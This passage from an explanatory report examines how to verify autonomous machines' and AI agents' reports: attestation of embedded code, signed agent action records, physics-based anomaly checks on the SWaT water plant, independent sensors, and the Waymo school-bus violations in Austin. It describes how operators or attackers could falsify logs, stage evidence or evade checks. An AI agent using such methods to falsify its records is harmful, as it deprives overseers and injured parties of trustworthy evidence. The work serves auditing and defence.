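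To demonstrate this, the team built a working fire sensor with a temperature and humidity sensor and a buzzer. The proof shows that the reading came from the correct input port, because the port's address is part of the program. But the proof would still be valid if someone caused a false alarm by holding a lighter under the sensor, so the paper's description of such devices as ones that "cannot lie" is too generous. The proof for the alarm program shows that the processor switched the buzzer's port on for two seconds, and it would still be valid if the wire to the buzzer had come loose.

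The keyed hash also can't prove to an outsider who produced a proof, because the device and the verifier share the secret key. A fire department that receives a proof knows it came from the sensor, but the department could have calculated the same proof itself. In a dispute between the department and the sensor's owner, a court would want a public-key signature instead.

APEX also requires the program to run without interruption, which is awkward for a robot that must respond to several sensors at once. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, extended proofs of execution to systems that must meet deadlines. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) applies these proofs to small neural networks. The proven program can include the step that reads the sensor, so one proof can cover the reading,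 the network's calculation and the result.

*Tiny-CFA* (2020) points out that APEX also does not protect by default against control-flow attacks, in which an intruder exploits a bug to make legitimate code run in the wrong order. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2018) had already tackled this problem in *OAT*, on somewhat larger ARM processors. They give the example of a robot arm whose software copies sensor data without checking its length. An attacker who controls the sensor sends too much data, which overflows into the memory holding the arm's next command and changes where the arm moves. Ordinary attestation does not detect this because the program itself hasn't changed.

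OAT records the path that the processor takes through an operation, such as moving the arm, and signs the record in a protected part of the chip. The verifier then retraces the path to see whether the program allows it. OAT also checks that important variables still have the values the program last gave them, which would expose the altered command. It slowed real embedded programs by 2.7% on average and made their files 13% larger.

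Drone software is harder to record because it makes decisions so fast. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, counted more than 3.1 million control-flow events per second during a test flight with the ArduCopter autopilot. Recording them all with existing methods added 522% to the running time, which would have stopped the drone flying. ARI divides the software into isolated compartments and records details only within the critical ones, along with the time of every transfer between compartments. When the critical compartments included the controller that keeps the drone level, the overhead fell to 10.7% and no real-time task missed its deadline.

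ARI covers a whole mission instead of a single command, which makes it the closest of these systems to a flight recorder. It could catch an attack that uses a flaw in a video library to make a delivery drone drop its package in mid-air. Wang and colleagues say it can help reveal a suspected attack on a sensor but cannot confirm one, because it covers only the software's behaviour.

In *ARTO*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (August 2026) describe the latest system in this line. It combines checks on the vehicle, which can block some attacks immediately, with a fuller check by a remote verifier. They tested it on robotic vehicle autopilots and report that it stayed within real-time limits and completed operations faster than the earlier methods they compared it with. This is encouraging for robots, but a large AI model that plans a delivery is far bigger than any program in these tests.

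### Records of what AI agents did

Several proposals from 2026 start from the AI model's side, with agents that call software tools, query databases or make payments. The proposals are meant to create records that an operator cannot secretly rewrite.

Sokolov starts from an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. The agent's own software writes this record, so Sokolov ties it to evidence from a security chip. The protocol hashes the recorded outcome with a fresh nonce and includes the hash in the chip's quote. An operator who later substitutes a different outcome invalidates the quote.

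Sokolov tested four cases. The verifier accepted a correct platform with a fresh quote. It reported a mismatch when the measurement standing in for the AI model changed, and an expired result when an old quote was reused with a new nonce. It rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine quote. The chip was emulated in software on one workstation and the record was synthetic, so Sokolov calls the result a demonstration of feasibility, not a hardware guarantee. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses a similar binding inside protected hardware to show that a particular safety filter processed a given input and produced the reported response.

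A genuine quote ties one outcome to one measured platform, but it does not show that the AI model would normally produce that outcome. Many models generate text partly at random, so a verifier cannot rerun the model on the same input and expect the same answer.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it and publishes it in a public tamper-evident log. An operator can't forge these receipts without the service's key. If the key leaks, which receipts remain valid depends on the log's own timestamps, because a thief could backdate the time written inside a receipt.

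This idea fits the parcel case unusually well. The lift could sign a receipt recording that it received a request for floor six at 14:03 and opened its doors there at 14:05. This evidence would come from the building, so nobody would need to trust the operator's server. Like the lift's ordinary records, the receipt wouldn't show that the robot got out, and a robot that drove up a ramp would generate no lift receipt. Figuera calls this kind of gap "suppression" and leaves it unsolved. He also warns that a service could collude with the operator and that a log could return only some of the matching receipts, and he notes that no services had adopted the protocol in 2026.

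*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) uses the same term as the APEX researchers, but more broadly. Its system aims to show that an agent acted only as a "contract" allowed. A planner proposes an action, a gateway approves or refuses it, an effector carries it out, and a recorder signs and hash-links each event. A validator then checks the finished record against rules, such as one that forbids any change after a refusal.

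The proof rests on seven assumptions:

- Nobody can forge the signatures.
- Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.
- The gateway is uncompromised.
- The recorder is uncompromised.
- Every lasting change inside the system's boundary appears in the record.
- The record lists every input that influenced an action.
- The recorder's clock never runs backwards.

The first two are standard in cryptography. Rhodes and Kang give the last three their own failure probabilities, ε_tc, ε_dep and ε_clock. If the gateway and recorder are sound, the chance that an attacker gets a false record accepted is at most ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock plus a negligible cryptographic term. The risk lies in those three values, which depend on how well a company runs its system rather than on the mathematics.

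Completeness of the record is the hardest assumption for a robot to meet. Rhodes and Kang show that it holds if the effector alone has the credentials to make changes and must obtain a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each one. A database can enforce this by rejecting changes from anyone else, but in a corridor a parcel can slide off a tray or a passer-by can pick it up without any credentials. Rhodes and Kang also stress that if a contract permits a harmful action, the record of that action is still valid.

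| Proposal | What its authors built | What they measured | Anything physical? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokolov | Synthetic action record tied to an emulated security chip | Four cases, all with the intended result | No |
| Figuera | Working receipt software with a mock log on a laptop | 0.45 ms to create a receipt and 0.28 ms to check one; 467 bytes each | No |
| Rhodes and Kang | Software prototype on one computer | About 2.7 ms added per execution; every injected forgery rejected | No |
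| Oswal and Cadeddu | Control system with four of its five parts in private pilots | No outcomes across deployments | No |

The delays are small enough for a delivery robot's high-level decisions, but 2.7 milliseconds would be too long for a motor controller that has to respond hundreds of times a second. The detection rate was perfect, but Rhodes and Kang injected kinds of tampering that break their rules by construction. They say the result confirms that the mechanism works but does not show that it is secure.

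### Signing at the sensor

All these records depend on readings that pass through other hardware and software before the recorder signs them. If malware alters a reading on the way, the signature covers the altered value. Signing readings as close to the sensor as possible reduces this risk. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) aims to protect data as it travels from the sensor to the register where a small processor first stores it. It reviews earlier designs, including one that attests the sensor's configuration along with the code that produced a reading. The configuration matters because a weight sensor set to the wrong scale can produce a properly signed but useless number.

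Sensor signing is best known from cameras. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for signed information about the origin and editing of images, video and sound. A camera that supports it hashes the picture, puts the hash in a small file with details such as the time and the device, and signs that file. Editing software can add signed entries. Anyone can check whether the picture still matches its signed file. A missing file proves little, because many programs remove it when they save or upload an image.

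The standard has also influenced records of what AI agents do. Figuera mentions a project called Agent Receipts, whose author describes it as C2PA credentials for agent actions. But the agent's own platform signs those receipts, so the signing key stays with the operator.

Suppose the parcel robot takes a signed photograph at 14:07 of a box beside a wall with a large "6" on it. The credential can show that this camera took the picture and that nobody has altered it since. But the camera would still be genuine and the signature valid if the box were empty, if someone had painted the 6 on the fifth-floor wall, or if a dishonest operator had held a high-resolution screen showing yesterday's delivery in front of the lens.

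A reading can be wrong without any dishonesty. If the robot's map is wrong, an uncompromised controller running approved software will still sign "floor 6", and every check in the RATS process will pass. The signature may even do harm here, because a judge or an insurance adjuster who hears that a log is cryptographically verified may assume that its contents are true.

Sokolov observes that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker, the verifier and whoever manages the keys. An operator also has physical access to the machine for as long as it likes. APEX, OAT and ARI mainly defend against intruders who attack through software or input data, rather than owners who tamper with the hardware.

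### Why an authentic record is still worth having

A fair criticism is that these methods prove what matters least to a customer, who wants to know where the parcel is, not whether a microcontroller's output memory was altered. The technology also costs money, and nobody has yet shown a complete version working across the four companies in the parcel example.

The methods still take away the easiest way to cheat, which is to edit the log after an accident. Such an edit takes minutes and requires no foresight. An operator can stage a scene only if it knows in advance that it will need one, and most accidents are unexpected. Lodged hashes also protect honest operators, who can show that they did not change the log after a complaint arrived.

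The Benavides case shows a more modest benefit. If the car had lodged a hash of its crash data with a third party, the hash would have shown the plaintiffs from the start that the data had once existed, and they could have asked for it by a specific identifier. The hash would not have recovered the video or settled whether Tesla had searched honestly.

Authentic records also help divide responsibility among companies. If the model provider signed an instruction to go to floor five, the robot's manufacturer has a good defence. If the instruction was for floor six and the robot's signed position log records floor six, but the parcel is on five, the robot's map becomes suspect. Neither record proves where the robot was, but each company would find it hard to deny what its own system sent.

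Requiring entries at regular intervals can make it harder to leave events out of a log. Suppose a recorder must sign a numbered entry every second, with position, motor current and acceleration, and submit the latest hash every minute. An operator who omitted the entry for a collision would leave a visible gap. To hide the collision, the operator would have to replace those seconds with invented readings before the next hash was due.

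Lodging hashes is probably the best place to start, since it needs little new hardware and works with existing recorders. It forces an operator to commit to its account early. To invent a delivery, someone must supply a full set of motor and position readings before knowing which cameras, door records or witnesses will turn up, which is much harder than changing a floor number afterwards.

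## Testing a machine's reports against physical laws

Checking whether readings are physically consistent with each other can expose ones that someone invented or a faulty sensor got wrong. If a car's log shows its speed dropping from 100 km/h to zero in one second, that is a deceleration of about 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity (2.8 g). Braking on a dry road rarely produces much more than 1 g, so either the log is wrong or the car hit something.

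A similar check could catch the parcel robot's confusion of the fifth floor with the sixth if the robot carried a barometer. Air pressure falls by about 12 pascals per metre of height. With storeys 3.5 metres high, riding a lift up six storeys lowers the reading by about 250 pascals, compared with about 210 for five. Ventilation adds some error, but a drop of 210 pascals would still be a reason to question a log entry of "floor 6".

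Engineers have used checks like these for more than forty years to find broken equipment. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) reviews the newer work on using them to detect deliberate tampering. Most of that work concerns water, power and chemical plants, where the physics is well understood and sensors already measure many of the relevant quantities.

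### From prediction to alarm

The check needs a model, meaning an equation that predicts the next reading from earlier readings and, ideally, from the commands sent to the machine. Engineers can derive the model from physical laws or fit it to past data. Urbina and colleagues found that models which include the commands do better than models built from past readings alone. The difference between the reported reading and the predicted one is the residual:

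r_k = y_k − ŷ_k

Here y_k is the reading reported at step k and ŷ_k is the prediction for that step.

For a water tank, the model is conservation of mass. The level should change by the water that flowed in, minus the water that flowed out, divided by the area of the base:

ĥ_k = h_(k−1) + (Q_in − Q_out) × Δt / A

Here h is the reported level, ĥ the predicted level, Q_in and Q_out the inflow and outflow, Δt the time between readings, and A the area.

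Suppose the tank has a base of 2 square metres, with 3.0 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 2.4 flowing out. The tank gains 0.6 cubic metres an hour, or 10 litres a minute, so its level should rise by 5 mm a minute. Each minute the model predicts a reading 5 mm higher than the last one, but the level sensor reports no change, so the residual is −5 mm.

Each minute, the prediction starts from the latest reported level. If it continued from the first reading of the day, small errors in the flow meters would add up. An inflow meter that reads 1% too high would make the prediction too high by 15 mm after an hour and 360 mm after a day. Restarting every minute limits that error to 0.25 mm per prediction.

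A single residual of 5 mm proves little, because a pump starting up can ripple the surface by that much. Several in a row are harder to dismiss. A cumulative test, which engineers call CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + |r_k| − b)

The total starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when S_k exceeds a chosen threshold. Engineers set b, the allowance for ordinary error, slightly above the typical size of the residual in normal operation, so that the total keeps falling back towards zero when nothing is wrong. Taking the larger of zero and the sum prevents the total from going negative during a long run of small residuals, which would delay a later alarm.

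With b = 2 mm, the flat report adds 3 mm to the total every minute, giving 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If the threshold is 12 mm, the alarm comes in the fifth minute, when the total first exceeds it. By then the flow meters have recorded a gain of 50 litres that the level sensor has not.

### Delay against false alarms

A lower threshold would catch the discrepancy sooner, but harmless disturbances could also cause false alarms. Suppose a pump starts and the surface sloshes, giving residuals of 6, 5, 4 and 1 mm over four minutes before the water settles. With the same allowance, the total goes to 4, 7, 9 and 8 mm, then falls back to zero.

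| Threshold | Alarm for the flat report | Water unaccounted for by then | Does the sloshing cause a false alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 mm | Minute 2 | 20 litres | Yes |
| 8 mm | Minute 3 | 30 litres | Yes |
| 12 mm | Minute 5 | 50 litres | No |
| 20 mm | Minute 7 | 70 litres | No |

Urbina and colleagues measured this trade-off on the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working purification plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They counted false alarms during eight hours of normal running and, in separate trials, measured how far a tank's true level could depart from a falsified one without setting off an alarm. With a cumulative test that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes, the gap stayed too small for the tank to overflow. A test that judged each residual separately prevented an overflow only at thresholds so tight that false alarms became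 very frequent.

The figure of 170 minutes is less precise than it looks, since it amounts to about three false alarms in eight hours. A control room might tolerate the resulting eight or nine a day, but an insurer monitoring fifty such plants would receive more than 400 a day and would probably stop reading them.

### Detection results from SWaT

SWaT has become a standard testbed for these methods because researchers attacked the plant over several days in 2015 and published labelled recordings. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results. It aims to let several water plants train a shared intrusion detector without showing one another their data, after first checking that each plant's data is consistent with physical laws. This check is close to what an outside investigator needs because it works on finished records and doesn't have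 to raise an alarm within minutes.

Their software extracted rules from a recording of the plant when it was not under attack. One kind of rule links a pump or valve to a flow meter. For example, a running pump passes roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump passes none. The other kind is the tank equation above, with coefficients fitted to the data. The team set each rule's tolerance at 1.5 times the residual that 99.9% of normal readings stayed within.

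Both kinds of rule detected recorded attacks. In one attack, the attackers made a tank's reported level fall while the flow meters showed the tank filling, which broke the tank rule. In another, they turned off a pump but the standby pump kept the water moving, so the data showed water still flowing past a stopped pump.

Over the whole record, the results were mixed:

| Rules in use | Attacks detected | Normal readings that broke a rule |
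| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12 of 35 | 0.21% |
| 9 | 20 of 35 | 0.36% |

Nijsse and colleagues counted an attack as detected if more than 1% of the readings taken during it broke a rule. They chose the nine-rule setting after the five rules missed a ten-hour attack that drained water between stages of the plant. The rules behind the score of 20 were therefore partly tuned to the attacks used to test them, and a new set of attacks would give a fairer figure. Nijsse and colleagues also cite an earlier audit by Cho and colleagues, in which similar rules flagged 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. Physical rules alone seem to catch between about a third and a little over half of the attacks in this record.

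The method did better against invented data. The team shifted the pump and valve records in genuine recordings by five minutes relative to everything else. Each value remained plausible by itself, but the pump records no longer matched the flows. The check rejected every altered batch from SWaT and none of the ten unaltered portions of data, which suggests that a test like this could catch a carelessly fabricated log.

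The approach depends heavily on what the plant measures. At WADI, a related testbed for water distribution, consumers draw water through pipes without meters, so the software found no reliable tank rule. Its seven pump and valve rules detected 3 of 14 attacks. The software found only three weak rules in data from a boiler and steam turbine, and every batch passed. Even at SWaT, the team had to leave out the chemical sensors. Their readings drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal week and the attack days as reagents ran down and probes fouled.

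Neural networks can learn relationships that nobody wrote down as a rule. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports a small network that missed 108 of 13,495 abnormal sequences from SWaT (0.8%) and raised false alarms on 342 of 16,496 normal ones (2.1%). These results can't be compared directly with the 20 out of 35 because they count short sequences, and one long attack can contain many of them.

Abnormal sequences also made up 45% of the test data, a share no real plant would have. If one sequence in 10,000 were abnormal, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 200 false alarms for each true one. A rule is also easier to explain to a court than a network's score, because an investigator can point to the equation that failed.

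Even a well-founded alarm does not identify its cause. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest on Industrial Control* (2018) describes a rule-based detector on SWaT that raised no false alarms during normal operation but could not distinguish an attack from the natural failure of a component. In the tank example, a leak of 10 litres a minute would keep the level flat, and the sensor would report it correctly. The alarm would still come in the fifth minute, and someone would have to inspect the tank to find the cause.

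### Movements that identify the software

Remote attestation checks a robot's software but not its movements. *PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) connects the two by letting the contents of a controller's memory influence the order of its physical operations. The resulting changes are small and do not affect the job's outcome, but they leave a distinctive pattern in the sensor readings.

As a simplified example, suppose a robot arm has to place four bolts in a tray and the order doesn't matter. There are 24 possible orders, and a hash of the controller's program and data selects one. A verifier who knows the hash of the approved software can work out which order to expect and compare it with the readings from the arm's joints. An altered program would have a different hash, and its order would match by luck about one time in 24. Checking a second round with a freshly selected order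 would reduce that to about one in 576.

Ghaeini and colleagues built their system on a real industrial controller driving a robot arm. It detected altered control programs and false sensor readings with 97% accuracy. That is encouraging for a physical machine, but the result covers only the attacks they tried, and a single accuracy figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

The order of the movements is also visible from outside, so a camera belonging to the building could in principle record it without access to the robot's controller. This would make the evidence much less dependent on the operator, but the order would still not show that each bolt was in place.

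### Which parts the checker has to trust

A residual test compares data with other data, so it works only if some of the data is true. Urbina and colleagues worked out how much by dividing a control system into the sensor, the controller that issues commands, and the actuator that carries them out, such as a pump or valve. If any two of these are trustworthy, the model can reveal tampering with the third. Trustworthy sensors alone are enough in most cases, except in some physical systems. If only the controller or only the actuator is trustworthy, tampering elsewhere may be impossible to detect from the data.

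Duplicate equipment doesn't necessarily help. SWaT has a backup for each of its six main controllers, but the backups neither prevented nor revealed the team's attacks, presumably because a backup that receives the same false reading makes the same error.

Comparing readings from different parts of a plant is more promising. Urbina and colleagues recorded network traffic at a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers and inserted false readings into the recording. Models that combined related signals from several controllers detected the false readings better than models of one signal at a time, because true readings from one controller can contradict false ones from another. This should also work when the machines belong to different companies, if the checker can get data from more than one of them.

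An outsider who has only the operator's data is in a weak position, because the operator usually controls the sensors, controllers and actuators, and the network that connects them. The operator may also supply the recording of "normal" behaviour used to fit the model. A checker should at least insist on fixing the model, the allowance and the threshold before any dispute, so that nobody can loosen them afterwards.

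Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of people relying on false readings. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing how fast they spun, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The operators were victims here, but an insurer or inspector looking at the same screens would also have been misled.

Checking data against a physical model cannot reveal false data that agree with the model, however tight the threshold. The remedy is a reading from a sensor that someone else owns and that reports through a separate channel. Signing readings at the sensor is no substitute, because it does not change who owns the sensor. If the operator rents the example tank, a float gauge owned by the landlord would show whether the level was really flat and distinguish a leak from a false report.

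### Power, vibration and sound

Machines draw current, heat up, vibrate and make noise, largely independently of what they report. A sensor reading of any one of these effects can conflict with a machine's report of what it did.

Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this with a chemical measurement at SWaT. They made the pump that adds acid to the water keep running after commands to stop, while it reported that it was off. A separate sensor measured the water's pH, and the team's model predicted how the pH should respond to each change in the pump, allowing for the delay before the water reacts. The cumulative test detected the mismatch between the measured and predicted pH, but a test of single residuals did not. Water with a pH below 5 would have damaged the plant's filters and pipes.

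The pump's electricity use would also have shown that it was running. Lifting 3.0 cubic metres of water an hour by ten metres takes about 82 watts, so a small pump that turns half its electricity into useful work would draw about 160 watts. If a meter on the pump's circuit shows 160 watts while the log records the pump as off, either the meter or the log is wrong. Power draw is weaker evidence that the pump moved any water, because a pump pushing against a closed valve also uses power. A flow meter or the level in the tank has to show where the water went.

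One practical advantage of power monitoring is that the electricity meter often belongs to the landlord or the power company, neither of which had any part in the machine's work. But if a meter serves a whole building and reports only a half-hourly total, a 160-watt load will be indistinguishable from the lights and computers. A checker would need a meter on the machine's own circuit or, for a mobile robot, on its charging station. The charging station shows how much energy the robot used over a trip, which could reveal that a delivery never took place but would hardly distinguish a delivery to the fifth floor from one to the sixth.

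A motor's vibration and sound depend on its speed. In a motor turning at 1,500 revolutions a minute, any slight imbalance shakes the housing 25 times a second (25 hertz). A vibration sensor clamped to the outside can therefore show whether the motor is running and how fast, without a connection to its controller. A microphone can do something similar from a distance, although neighbouring machines and echoes make the recording harder to interpret. At Natanz, a vibration sensor with its own display might have shown the changes in the centrifuges' speed.

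These measurements need a baseline, just as the tank does. Bearing wear, varying loads and replaced parts can alter a machine's sound, so a checker has to record normal operation and update that record after maintenance. Someone also has to install the sensor before the event, which is easier for a site's owner than for an injured person who arrives a week later.

### Separate safety systems and guidance on AI

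Process plants already have a second set of measurements, installed to prevent accidents. A chemical works or refinery typically has a basic control system that runs the process day to day and a safety instrumented system that acts when a limit is breached. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and shutdown equipment, such as a valve that stops the flow.

The standard for these systems is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first edition (IEC, 2003), since replaced, set requirements for relying on the ordinary control system as a layer of protection and for preventing common-cause failures across layers. To avoid such failures, the safety system is normally separate from the control system. If both read the same level sensor, a stuck sensor could cause an overflow and also prevent the shutdown that should have stopped it.

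In the tank example, the safety system might be a float switch at 1.5 metres that closes the inlet valve. If the level starts at 1.0 metre and rises by 5 mm a minute, the switch will trip after 100 minutes, while the residual test raises its alarm after five. But the switch works even if the level sensor, the flow meters and the model are all wrong.

An investigator can check the operator's log against the safety system's record. If the log shows a constant water level all afternoon but the safety system recorded a high-level trip at 3:40, the investigator has reason to doubt the log. If there was no trip, and the switch was working, the investigator can conclude only that the water never reached the switch. The safety system detects only when a few dangerous limits are crossed, so its record can't confirm the levels the log reports below them.

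IEC 61511 separates the safety system from the control system to protect against shared faults. The safety system therefore has an independent sensor and often an independent data path, but it normally still belongs to the plant. Products that integrate control and safety functions can reduce this separation. An outsider who wants to use a plant's safety record as a second source should ask which sensors, power supplies and networks the two systems share.

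In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers AI in the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises training plant staff to check an AI system's output with alternative sensors, such as vibration sensors, temperature sensors, voltage readings and human senses. An engineer can independently check a report that a pump is idle by touching the pump to feel whether it is running.

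The guidance is more demanding where AI changes the control logic. It recommends using safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings or changes of state to trigger human intervention. It also recommends that plants set thresholds for returning to control without AI. The guidance says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

CISA also asks plants to log the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps, and to give each AI system an identity in the log distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. An investigator could then tell whether a person or the AI opened a valve. CISA prefers that plants send data to AI systems by pushing it out of the plant, without giving anyone outside permanent access. A plant could use the same kind of one-way link to send its readings to an insurer or regulator as they are made.

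The guidance is voluntary and is written for the companies that own and operate plants. It recommends a second sensor to check the AI, but the same company controls that sensor, so it could follow every recommendation and still be the only source of data about what its plant did.

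## Observation by sensors the operator does not control

A second sensor is most useful to an outsider when the operator does not own it. Schools, shops, transport agencies and private drivers already film streets and buildings for their own purposes, and their cameras also record autonomous machines. The best-documented example comes from Austin, Texas, where school bus cameras filmed driverless taxis illegally passing the buses before and after the operator announced it had fixed the problem.

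### School buses in Austin

In Texas, vehicles must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and the stop sign on its side swung out. The Austin Independent School District fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who don't stop, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The vehicle's registered owner gets a ticket by mail. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the registered owner of its driverless taxis.

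Austin's bus drivers had not reported any trouble with Waymo's cars. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, says the district discovered the violations when it reviewed its own video. An incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 prompted the review. A Waymo car there stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, learned of that incident from the media and opened an evaluation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA infers that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

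Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. The cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could determine that it was in the way and drive on. Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November, told the district that day that updates were in place, and finished the installation on 17 November.

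The district replied on 20 November in a letter headed *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). The district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the morning and afternoon school runs. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

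Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because some cars may still have been running the old software at the time. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. The district told CBS News for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) that Waymo had received its 20th citation as of 1 December, after the installation was complete. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

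| Date of the count | Number | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Violations in Austin since the school year began |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 | Citations to Waymo in Austin |
| 10 December 2025 | 12 | Citations that Waymo attributed to the software defect |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Violations in Austin since the school year began |
| 9 March 2026 | 25 | Tickets from Austin ISD since August |
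| 6 November 2026 | Confidential | All incidents NHTSA had identified |

The count of 25 tickets comes from The Texas Tribune (2026), which Pickford told that Waymo had paid each one on time. The 25th is probably for a violation on 14 January that federal investigators also mention. Other press counts from that winter differ slightly. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* gives at least 22 after the violation of 19 December, and Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23 on 29 January. The count for Atlanta's schools was six cases in early December and nine for the period from May 2025 to 29 January.

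### Recall and federal investigations

Regulators followed the district's evidence closely. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused service as the district wanted, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it five days later. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

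The recall was the legal paperwork for the update that Waymo had finished installing on 17 November, and it added no new software to the cars. Reports that violations continued "after the update and after the recall" can therefore give the impression that two remedies failed, when there was only one. Waymo collected more data in early December, when the district lent it seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars.

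The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened its own case on 23 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but opening a query does not mean it has found that the fix failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026.

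NHTSA's documents give different fleet sizes because they count different things. The recall covered all 3,067 driverless-capable cars that had run the affected software. The query covers 2,895. The most likely explanation is that Waymo took 172 of the recalled cars out of service during the intervening eleven months, but this is an inference. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* puts the 2,895 at nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. Neither number is a count of the cars that passed a bus.

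NHTSA's "majority" is hard to reconcile with Austin's figures, in which 19 of the 25 known cases came before 17 November and only about six after it. NHTSA must therefore have counted later incidents outside Austin, or later ones in Austin that never led to a ticket. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the filing withholds both the total and the number that came from the manufacturer. NHTSA had asked Waymo for its internal field reports as well as citations, so Waymo's own records may have revealed more violations than the outside cameras did.

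Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, the fix may also still have had an effect. The faulty release was in use for about 13 weeks before the installation finished, and almost 51 weeks passed between then and the query. Even at half the old weekly rate, the longer period would produce more incidents. In Austin the rate fell from about 1.5 a week before 17 November to about 0.4 a week between then and 9 March. These rates aren't adjusted for school holidays or changes in the number of cars. The drop is consistent with Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but incidents continued after Waymo's November letter had led the district to expect them to stop.

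The fix may also have removed one cause and left others. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect, but by the date of the last citation, Austin alone had recorded 19 violations. At least seven of Austin's violations therefore either led to no citation that Waymo knew of or had, in Waymo's view, a different cause. One of the January violations had a cause that the update did not address.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

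NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of that violation. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, a road with two lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

The car then sent a question to remote assistance, the service through which a human elsewhere can advise it: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

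An investigator with only the bus video would see a Waymo car stop, wait and then pass. The recall was meant to correct exactly this behaviour, so the investigator would naturally conclude that the software fix had failed. Waymo's record of the exchange, on its own, would show that the car sent a sensible question and followed the answer, but not that the answer was wrong. Together, the two records show that the signals were active and that a human had told the car they were not.

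The combination also changes who has something to explain. The software had recognised a possible school bus and stopped, but it then let one agent's mistaken answer override that caution. Because Waymo had designed this procedure, blaming the agent does not clear the company. That makes Waymo's record of the exchange more believable than one that let it blame a stranger.

The evidence does not explain why the agent answered "No". The picture could have been unclear or delayed, or the agent could have been careless. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

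Only Waymo could supply the footage needed to answer that question. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent six weeks before this incident, is an example of a thorough request. In it, NHTSA asked Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, all video of remote assistance, and a synchronised display of the car's planned path and its predictions about other road users. The bus cameras could not have provided either of the last two items.

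### Comparison with human drivers

Humans drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January. Three of them went by in the lane next to the bus after the Waymo car had stopped. A fourth passed in the other eastbound lane before the agent replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past the bus. The NTSB describes only the driverless Waymo car as having stopped before passing.

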